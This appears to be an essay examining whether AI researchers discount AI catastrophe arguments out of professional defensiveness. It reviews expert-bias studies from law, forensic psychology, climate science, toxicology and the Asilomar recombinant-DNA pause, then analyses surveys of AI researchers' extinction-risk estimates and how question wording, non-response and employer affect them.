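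An AI risk campaigner faces the same difficulty when presenting loss of control as an engineering problem for talented researchers to solve. Some worried experts see it that way. Others think that nobody knows how to solve the problem in time and that companies should stop building more capable systems until somebody does. If the second group used the hopeful version to recruit researchers, they would be promoting a belief they consider false. Researchers who later discovered this might trust the next warning less.

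A writer can remove an insult such as "reckless" from an essay without weakening its argument, but an accusation is harder to remove. A writer who argues that making AI systems more capable leaves less time to learn how to control them also implies that the people doing this work are adding to the danger. AI researchers will notice the accusation however politely the writer puts it, and leaving it out would deprive them of the part of the argument that bears most directly on their own choices.

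## How experts in other fields handled unwelcome evidence

A few experiments have tested how judges, forensic psychologists and working scientists handle questions in their own fields, and the results conflict. Judges ignored the politics of legal disputes that divided the public, but forensic psychologists scored the same offenders differently depending on which side they thought had hired them. The experts in these experiments were never told that their own profession was dangerous, as technical experts are when they hear AI risk arguments. The closest evidence comes from surveys of engineers, meteorologists and toxicologists, and from the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974.

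### Judges who ignored the politics of a case

*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) gave two invented legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In the littering problem, participants decided whether people who left reusable water containers in the desert had discarded debris in a wildlife preserve. Some read that the defendants were helping immigrants, and others that they were construction workers. In the disclosure problem, a family planning centre either supported or opposed abortion rights, and a police officer had warned it that a job applicant belonged to a group on the other side of the debate. Participants decided whether the officer had broken a confidentiality law even if he did not know his act was illegal.

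Both laws were ambiguously worded, but the defendants' politics were legally irrelevant. Those politics still strongly affected the public's verdicts. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% thought the people helping immigrants had broken the littering law, and only 41% thought the construction workers had. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The table combines both problems and shows a statistical model's estimate of how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values.

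| Group | Effect of values, in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges clearly differed from the public. The lawyers did too, but there were too few of them to rule out a modest bias. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' results were 20 times more probable if values had no effect on them than if the effect was 10 points. For the lawyers, that ratio was only about two, and their results fitted a 5-point effect just as well as no effect.

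Everyone also rated the seriousness of risks such as global warming and legal marijuana. Here judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines, much as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training protects people only while they are reasoning in the way it taught them. In their account, experienced lawyers recognise which features of a case matter, as a chess master recognises a strong position, and so ignore the rest. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this ability "situation sense". The law students, who had acquired only some of it, fell between the lawyers and the public.

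The contrast between legal problems and risks is less reliable because the two tasks were different. The defendants in the legal problems varied at random, which can reveal bias. On the risk questions, judges only gave their opinions, and two judges may disagree about global warming because they have read different things or trust different scientists. To show that judges lose their impartiality outside the law, an experimenter would have to give them something like the gun ban table from Kahan's numeracy experiment.

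An older experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, compared two legal tasks. Political views affected whether law students, but not judges, admitted evidence about the death penalty as a deterrent. Both groups tended to follow their politics when they ruled on whether the death penalty was constitutional. That question calls for a moral judgement, so following their politics was not necessarily a bias. The results suggest that professional rules limit the influence of people's values most where the rules are definite.

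Kahan and colleagues cautiously extend their result to scientists, arguing that it gives some reason to doubt that cultural values distort climate scientists' findings, and that experiments on the public provide no evidence about experts working within their own field. A direct study of the scientists would be stronger evidence. By the same argument, AI researchers deserve some presumption of fairness when they judge whether an experiment really showed a model deceiving its users.

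### Experts who thought they knew who was paying

Forensic psychologists also work within their own field when they assess an offender, but their training did not keep them impartial. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who believed they were helping with a large legal case, to score the files of real sex offenders. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts first received two days of training in two standard methods of assessing risk. Each then met a supposed attorney for either the prosecution or the defence, who made mildly slanted remarks and hinted at further paid work. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the meeting lasted 15 minutes and only four of the 108 guessed the truth.

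Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on a checklist of psychopathic traits than those who thought they were working for the defence. Murrie's team then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. That effect is five times the average effect of self-affirmation on acceptance of health messages.

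In real trials, a gap could arise because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. Murrie's team ruled out that explanation by assigning the sides at random. Experience, specialism and attitudes to sex offenders did not predict the gap either. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, a risk scale that Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes as more structured and less dependent on personal judgement. The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts, the defence's or both had moved away from an impartial score.

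The best explanation for this pattern is who hired the experts, whether the influence came through loyalty, the hope of more work or the attorney's remarks. Identity threat does not explain it, since neither a high nor a low score reflected badly on the expert. An AI company could therefore influence its researchers' judgement even if the AI risk argument did not threaten their view of themselves. Those researchers would have far more reason for loyalty than someone who had spent a day on a case for $400.

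Later experiments have been less consistent. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Each participant played an expert witness hired by the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants assigned to the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those assigned to the alleged victim's side. The study is a weaker test of experts than Murrie's because all the participants were playing a role, more than half were still students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology.

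Half of the participants also used a structured method designed for intelligence analysts, comparing each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. This made no significant difference to their ratings or to which evidence they stressed. Otzipka and Volbert describe similarly disappointing results from milder remedies, such as asking people to consider alternative scenarios. In one of those studies, letters from opposing lawyers produced no bias to correct.

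The German result suggests that two AI researchers who give the same probability of catastrophe in a survey might still describe the evidence very differently to a journalist or a minister, each stressing what suits their employer.

Experts are poor at noticing this bias in themselves. According to Pacific Standard, when Murrie's team sent participants their scores, public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (2021) reports that forensic evaluators see more bias in colleagues than in themselves, and that they recommend willpower and introspection as remedies.

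### Scientists and studies they disagree with

Jonathan Koehler (1993) asked whether scientists rate a study more highly when they like its result. He used reports of an invented telepathy experiment, in which one person tries to send an image to another in mild sensory isolation. The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes the procedure. Koehler sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of sceptics' organisations either a well-designed study or a poor one, with results for or against telepathy. About a third replied. Both groups gave higher ratings to studies whose results matched their beliefs.

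The sceptics showed slightly more bias than the parapsychologists, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. The identity-threat explanation would predict the opposite, because a negative result implies that the parapsychologists' subject may not exist, whereas a sceptical chemist whose hobby is debunking telepathy could accept a positive result and keep her career. Prior belief explains the finding better. Telepathy conflicts with much established science, so a sceptic has good reason to suspect an error in any study that finds it. Koehler analysed the problem with Bayes' rule and concluded that the scientists' behaviour might be defensible.

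He also found that agreement affected general judgments, such as overall quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This fits the result from the forensic scales. An AI researcher has more room for bias when judging whether a paper on loss of control is "convincing" than when judging whether its test environment gave the model a realistic chance to escape.

Other studies suggest that Koehler's result extends beyond telepathy. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) cites an analysis of published papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the authors' hypotheses.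 This pattern could arise if scientists check their calculations only when the results disappoint them. It could also arise if journals reject papers with disappointing results, because any errors in those papers would not be published.

Their prior beliefs might justify most of these scientists' resistance to the evidence. Philip Tetlock's long study of professional political forecasters, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), accounted for this by judging experts against their own probability estimates. He asked some of them in advance how probable an event would be if their own theory were right and if a rival theory were right. These answers gave him each expert's likelihood ratio. When events went against them, the experts lowered their confidence by much less than their own figures required. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that it would happen later, or that an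 outside shock had spoiled the test.

Tetlock's result comes closer than Koehler's to showing defensive reasoning, because Tetlock's experts had agreed on the rules and their reputations were at stake. It is still not conclusive, because an unexpected shock really can spoil a test, and someone who hears about it afterwards has information that the original estimate didn't include.

Research psychologists handled unwelcome evidence better. *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (McDiarmid et al., 2021) recorded psychologists' beliefs about well-known findings in their field before and after four large projects repeated the experiments. The psychologists changed their minds about as much as they had said they would, although less than they should have under a Bayesian model that assumed they trusted the new results. They did not become more critical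 of replications that contradicted them. Personal investment in an effect made no detectable difference either, which is evidence against the idea that experts generally defend the work they built their careers on. But losing a favourite finding is less threatening than learning that one's profession may cause a catastrophe.

### Feedback and room for judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had spent years on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The subject has to contain regular patterns, and the expert needs repeated chances to learn them from prompt and clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict tomorrow's rain. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of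 the time.

Forensic psychologists get much worse feedback. Someone they describe as dangerous may stay locked up for years, so they never learn whether he would have offended again. The checklist of psychopathic traits also requires judgements about personality that no later event can prove right or wrong. With so little feedback, slight pressure from an attorney can affect the score without the expert noticing.

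Judges fit this pattern less well, because a court rarely discovers that it misread an ambiguous law. Judges instead learn how other judges reason, by studying precedents and by having their own rulings overturned on appeal. This teaches them to agree with one another and to disregard the parties' politics. Agreement among trained people is a large part of what makes a legal answer correct, but a whole scientific profession can agree and be wrong, so training that produces consensus would not be enough in science.

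AI researchers get excellent feedback on some questions, such as whether a new training method raises a model's score, which they often learn within days. They get no feedback on whether a system much more capable than today's would escape human control, because nobody has built one. This is another reason to trust their judgment of a particular experiment more than their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, whether or not they are worried about AI risk.

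### Alberta's engineers and climate change

The Canadian province of Alberta depends heavily on oil, and many of its engineers and geologists earn their living from it. For *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012), Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer analysed survey answers from 1,077 members of the province's professional association for engineers and geoscientists. They sorted respondents by how they explained climate change and what they wanted done about it.

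Even in an oil province, the profession was divided over climate science. The largest group, 36%, believed people were the main cause of climate change and supported the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that then limited emissions. Another 24% considered climate change a natural cycle that posed no serious danger. 17% blamed both people and nature but doubted that anyone could do much, 10% stressed the cost of regulation, and 5% saw a mixture of causes and wanted regulation.

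Opponents of regulation were more likely to be senior, older, male, geoscientists and employed in oil and gas. Supporters were more likely to be younger, female, lower in their organisations and working for government. Lefsrud and Meyer interpret much of what the opponents wrote as an effort to defend their industry and their own standing as experts.

The identity-threat explanation predicts this pattern, since the people with most invested in oil were the least willing to blame it for warming. But the doubters also tended to differ from other respondents in employer, seniority, sex, age and discipline, and probably in political views. Geologists know that the climate changed enormously long before anyone burned oil, so a natural explanation comes easily to them. That knowledge gives them a reason for doubt, but it does not show what caused the recent warming. Employment and politics probably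 explain more of the division than a threat to self-image does, but a survey cannot separate these causes.

Among the cases here, the Alberta engineers most resemble AI researchers. Both groups are skilled, built the technology in question, and depend on it for their pay. Both also know a neighbouring subject better than the one in dispute. But climate scientists had measured the warming and largely agreed on its cause, so an observer can say which engineers were mistaken. No outside group of specialists has comparable evidence about loss of control of AI. A senior AI researcher who dismisses the risk may therefore not be making the same mistake as a senior oil executive who dismisses warming, even if the two look alike.

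Lefsrud and Meyer (2013) later proposed, in *Risk Management Approach Could Motivate Climate Change Action*, that campaigners stop arguing about belief and appeal to the value of being prepared in case drastic regulation arrives. This framing affirms engineers' identity, because they manage risks for a living. Lefsrud and Meyer did not test it, and an engineer could accept it without changing his mind about the climate, since he would only have to expect new laws.

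### Meteorologists and a neighbouring subject

Meteorologists disagreed about climate change even though accepting it does not discredit their work, because they did not cause it. In *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (2014), Neil Stenhouse and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 members of the American Meteorological Society, about a quarter of those invited. Only 52% said that the world was warming and that people were the main cause.

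Among climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 93% said that people had contributed to the warming, compared with 59% of meteorologists and atmospheric scientists who did not publish. Liberals were also more likely than conservatives to attribute the warming to people. But the best predictor of respondents' views was how much agreement they thought existed among climate scientists.

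Members who saw a consensus may have deferred to it, as people sensibly do on questions outside their speciality, or they may have assumed that competent colleagues agreed with them. Although a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations, it can show that scientific training and daily work with weather models did not remove the effect of politics on members' views of a closely related question.

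Knowledge and political views explain the meteorologists' opinions about climate change better than employment or a threat to their profession. Some forecasters may have felt slighted by climate modellers who claimed to see decades ahead when nobody could forecast next month's weather, but the survey did not measure that. The comparison with AI is still useful because forecasting rain and projecting the climate draw on much of the same physics, yet skill at one is a poor guide to opinions about the other. Training a language model and predicting what its distant successors will do may be no more alike. It is unclear, though, who in AI corresponds to the climate specialists. People who study AI risk full time know the arguments best, but many chose the work because they were already worried, and they have no record of successful predictions comparable to climate scientists' record on warming.

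### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists study whether chemicals harm people, and some work for chemical manufacturers. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology and members of the public. The toxicologists paid much more attention to dose, while the public tended to regard any contact with a harmful chemical as dangerous.

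But the toxicologists were sharply divided on whether animal experiments can predict a chemical's effect on people, a question at the centre of their field. Those in industry regarded chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found something similar about nuclear waste when they surveyed about 1,000 scientists and engineers for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Those in universities or in state and local government saw more risk than business consultants and those in federal bodies or private laboratories. Life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers.

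The obvious explanation for the difference among toxicologists is their employer, which could affect their views in several ways. Companies may hire people who are relaxed about chemicals, and people who distrust chemical companies may not apply. Toxicologists in industry may also see many products that pass their safety tests, while those in government mostly hear about the ones that go wrong. Either group would then be generalising honestly from an unusual sample. Murrie's experiment makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to selection, because it shows that an employer can influence experts assigned to it at random. But it does not measure how much of the difference among toxicologists arose that way.

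Neither survey supports identity threat specifically. If the thought of doing harm made toxicologists defensive, university researchers who had spent decades developing useful chemicals should have reacted like their colleagues in industry, but the surveys did not ask about that. AI researchers have to extrapolate from present models to much more capable ones, much as toxicologists had to extrapolate from mice to people. When experts dispute how to extrapolate, they can defend very different conclusions, and an employer's interests can more easily affect which one they choose. Nobody can learn from an extinction after it happens, whereas toxicologists do eventually learn something from patients and exposed workers.

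### Biologists who raised the alarm themselves

Molecular biologists behaved differently in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists, including Robert Pollack, warned him that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg was not convinced of the danger, but he could not rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

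In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in which they asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The signatories were leaders of the field, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic technique, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

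About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They considered some experiments too dangerous to do at all. The American government issued rules along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

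This episode is evidence that scientists can accept bad news about their own work. Knowledge explains much of their response, because the people who understood the technique were the first to see what might go wrong, and specialists in animal viruses quickly saw the danger in Berg's plan. Professional identity may have encouraged the warning rather than prevented it, since a biologist who called for caution could feel that they and their profession were acting responsibly. Many biologists also remembered what physicists had gone through over the atomic bomb.

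The remedy was also mild. It delayed a few kinds of experiment for months, left scientists in charge of the rules and held off stricter laws that politicians might have written. Even so, some scientists objected: Watson, who had signed the letter, argued against restrictions at Asilomar, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that temporary guidelines would harden into law. Historians such as Susan Wright have criticised the organisers for confining the meeting to laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and the wider ethics of altering life. A profession may find it easier to admit a hazard it knows how to contain.

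Berg doubted that others could easily repeat Asilomar. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he stressed that most of the biologists had worked for public institutions, and warned that agreement comes too late once company scientists dominate a field. Some commercial interest existed in 1974, since Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November, but it was tiny compared with the money now invested in AI.

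Hinton and Bengio are the closest parallel to Berg, since they also helped create the technique they warn about, but the hazards are less alike. Biologists could list the dangerous experiments and test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Those who fear loss of control often object to making AI systems more capable at all, which is most of what their colleagues do. Asilomar therefore shows that leading researchers can take a warning about their own work seriously when the danger is specific and the remedy limited, but it is much weaker evidence of how they respond to a warning about their whole field.

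### What changes after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who were still alive.

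After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" found that outsiders published more in a field after one of its star scientists died. The study did not measure what anyone believed, so it does not prove that eminent scientists suppress ideas that threaten them, though people often cite it as proof. Few of the stars had held positions on journals or grant committees from which they could have blocked rivals. Outsiders may simply have decided that competing with the best person in a field was a poor use of time, and worked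 elsewhere until there was more room. The star might have welcomed their ideas, or rejected them for good reasons. Newcomers had more trouble entering when the star's close collaborators controlled journals and funding, which may reflect bias in some cases but may equally reflect a well-organised field with high standards.

Planck's claim about individuals has fared poorly in at least one famous case, British scientists' response to Darwin. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution.

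Influence and the choice of research topics explain Azoulay's result better than identity, employment or politics do. The result is only loosely similar to the dispute over AI risk. AI research attracts so many newcomers and so much money that one person would struggle to keep others out, and its most eminent figures disagree with each other. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about the danger late in their careers, while LeCun, from the same generation, did not. If work on loss of control increased after a prominent sceptic retired, that would show that more people had chosen to study the subject, but not that the sceptic had judged it unfairly.

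## What surveys of AI researchers show about who is worried

Most AI researchers who answer surveys do not dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe. The typical respondent puts the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at around 5%, but thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Fewer researchers reject the risk, then, than the public dispute between Hinton and LeCun suggests. If identity threat were the main reason some researchers reject it, those with the most invested in building AI should worry least, but the available comparisons show little sign of that.

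### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses.

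Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Of the respondents, 38% gave it at least a 10% chance and 42% gave it less than 5%. The share who rejected the risk outright is smaller than 42%, because that group includes people who answered 2% or 3%, which is a high probability for an outcome this bad.

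Many respondents were also both optimistic and worried. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. A study that sorted researchers into believers and deniers would therefore misdescribe many of them.

Most respondents also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The table compares these answers with those to the general question about outcomes.

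| What the question asked about | Respondents | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |

Answers to the second question in the table had a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if eight people in ten said 5% and the other two said 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16%. A journalist could accurately quote either number, and readers would get a very different impression of the field depending on which one it was.

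AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. These figures are not much higher than those for 2023, when 51% gave at least a 10% chance under one wording of the question and 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

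In 2016, 49% of the AI researchers surveyed wanted safety research to have more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 68% did in a 2019 survey by a different team. But both teams defined safety broadly, so a researcher who worried only about biased hiring software could have supported giving it more priority.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When Grace's team asked in 2023 which rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate and 39% chose a faster one. The two questions differ too much to measure how far opinion moved, and someone may favour a slowdown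 because of unemployment or cyberattacks without expecting extinction. Still, if a majority of the field now wants to slow its own most advanced work, dislike of a slowdown cannot be a general reason for rejecting the risk.

### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 respondents who were asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave slightly higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher. The difference of four percentage points could be due to chance, but describing a specific mechanism may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

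Respondents' forecasts of AI progress were even less stable. Some gave the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others gave the chance that this would happen by certain dates. Forecasts averaged 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate and worked one out when they saw the question.

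In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, Ezra Karger and others found that college graduates who saw examples of the odds of unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were lower by a factor of nearly a million than those of graduates who did not. Researchers with mathematical training may be less swayed by such examples, but some of those who wrote 5% may only have meant that the risk was small and worth mentioning.

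AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys, points out that all four questions about extinction or comparable outcomes had medians of 5% or 10%. The wording of a single question is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But none of the four questions compared the risk with other rare events, so the answers to all of them could still contain the same error.

Estimates also depend on how severe an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts saw one another's ratings and could revise their own. Assuming nobody took further precautions, they judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and self-replication, their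 average estimate was 21.5%.

These probabilities look much more alarming than those from AI Impacts, but this study counts a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an expert could expect several AI catastrophes by 2030 and still reject every argument that AI will cause extinction.

An open question produced very different results. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risks. The team argues that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions.

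However, a survey that lets researchers name only one worry doesn't record their others. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and still name false information, because it is already happening. The 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests that many think this way. Respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information drew "extreme concern" from the largest share of respondents, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. The London and Berkeley surveys therefore broadly agree that AI researchers have other priorities, even though many consider extinction possible.

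### Researchers who did not answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarmist views. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the survey.

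AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known that the survey asked about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, which suggests that few sceptics quit in disgust. On its funders, AI Impacts says that money for this kind of work is easy to find and that, to reduce this bias, it spent much of the grant on paying respondents.

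The completion rate shows only that people who started the survey were willing to continue. It doesn't show what the other 85% believed, and their answers could change the headline median. Among respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%. A difference of ten percentage points between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible. But the median might then still be 3% or 4%, which would hardly show that the field dismisses the danger.

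AI Impacts' best evidence that its sample wasn't full of campaigners comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, and they are very unlikely to have taken part out of passion for the subject. But because they had barely considered the question, we can learn little from their estimates about what experts conclude after examining it.

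Non-response is a particular problem in studying identity threat, because the researchers who find the subject most threatening may be the ones who don't respond. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and based on a tiny informal poll, such people might make up 10% of non-respondents. If all of them would have given a chance below 5%, and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 53%. So AI Impacts is probably right that such refusals do not drive the overall result. But a survey without these people would still lack some of the clearest potential cases of defensiveness.

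The London survey has the same problem, but worse. According to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, the survey's response rate was 4% and the survey team excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Its larger sample reduces random error but not bias in who replied. Its 3% figure could be too low if the survey attracted people who care mainly about AI's present effects on society, or too high if it attracted people with strong fears.

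### Do those with most at stake worry least?

Senior researchers have usually spent more years advancing AI than junior ones, so if identity threat reduces concern, they should be less worried. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had "little effect" on the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. This is evidence against a large effect of career investment, but it is not decisive, because everyone in the sample had published at a leading venue and so even the junior researchers had a good deal invested. Eminent researchers may also have other achievements to fall back on, which, according to Steele's theory, should make the threat easier to bear.

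AI Impacts reports that respondents in industry and in universities both gave median extinction risks of at least 5%. Staff whose pay depends on AI products were therefore not dismissing the risk as a group. The two medians could still differ moderately, for example if one was 5% and the other 10%. "Industry" also includes people who detect credit card fraud at banks, whose work has little to do with the systems that the risk arguments describe.

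Alexander goes further and says that experts outside the big AI companies are just as concerned as those inside. He is answering people who accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger for profit, which is the reverse of the identity-threat charge. The 2024 survey he relies on consisted mostly of academics, so it is better evidence that many outsiders are worried than that the two groups are equally worried. Some insiders are clearly worried, since 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for ways to slow automated AI development. However, the signatories volunteered, so their views may not be typical of employees at these companies.

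Comparisons between fields are even harder to make. In 2022, 36% of surveyed researchers at computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. These researchers work on language technology, so the identity threat should be strong for them. But only about 5% of the target group took part, and no survey included the same question for comparable researchers in other fields. AI safety researchers are more worried than their colleagues, as Field's survey also found, but many chose AI safety because they were already worried.

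People who do not build AI offer a more useful comparison. Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. The expert sample was small, and superforecasters may underestimate a technology they know less well. Still, if defensiveness were the main reason for low estimates, people whose careers have nothing to do with AI should not give the lowest ones.

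The London survey supports the same conclusion. O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, but found that the two groups assessed and ranked the risks similarly. Most members of the public have no professional reason to avoid thinking about extinction, so if researchers neglected it mainly to protect themselves, the public should rank it much higher than researchers do. However, the team took the public's opinions from existing surveys, so some of the questions may not have matched.

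Tech Brew (2025) quotes a related conclusion, apparently from an earlier report on the same survey, that "distance lends enchantment" in AI. Researchers closest to the technology were more uncertain about it. This could be evidence against defensiveness, since someone protecting a career would be expected to want certainty that the work was safe. But uncertainty could also be comfortable for a researcher who would rather not draw a conclusion.

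The clearest hint of defensiveness in the 2023 survey is the gap between how important researchers considered a risk and how much they valued working on it now. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of those surveyed, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than work on other AI problems.

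Some respondents may have accepted the argument in principle while protecting their own research from its consequences. Others may have thought that nobody could make progress on the problem until AI was more advanced, which was reasonable for people who expected machines to need another 24 years to match humans at every task. That reason for waiting has since weakened. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure will stay beyond AI for long. Some researchers say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task but seem to live as before. Plenty of people outside AI research also carry on as usual after accepting alarming forecasts, so this behaviour need not come from a threat to professional identity.

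### Why group differences do not reveal the cause

Even if company staff were much less worried than academics, that would not show that building AI makes people defensive. As with the toxicologists in industry, those who took company jobs may have been less worried to begin with.

The absence of a gap between industry and academic researchers is just as hard to interpret. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason to join a leading AI company, and more reason to fear AI. Suppose that academics put the risk at 10% on average, and that people who join these companies arrive with an average estimate of 15%, which defensiveness then lowers to 10%. A survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though defensiveness had cut the recruits' estimate by a third. The similar medians in industry and universities therefore neither support nor refute the identity-threat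 explanation.

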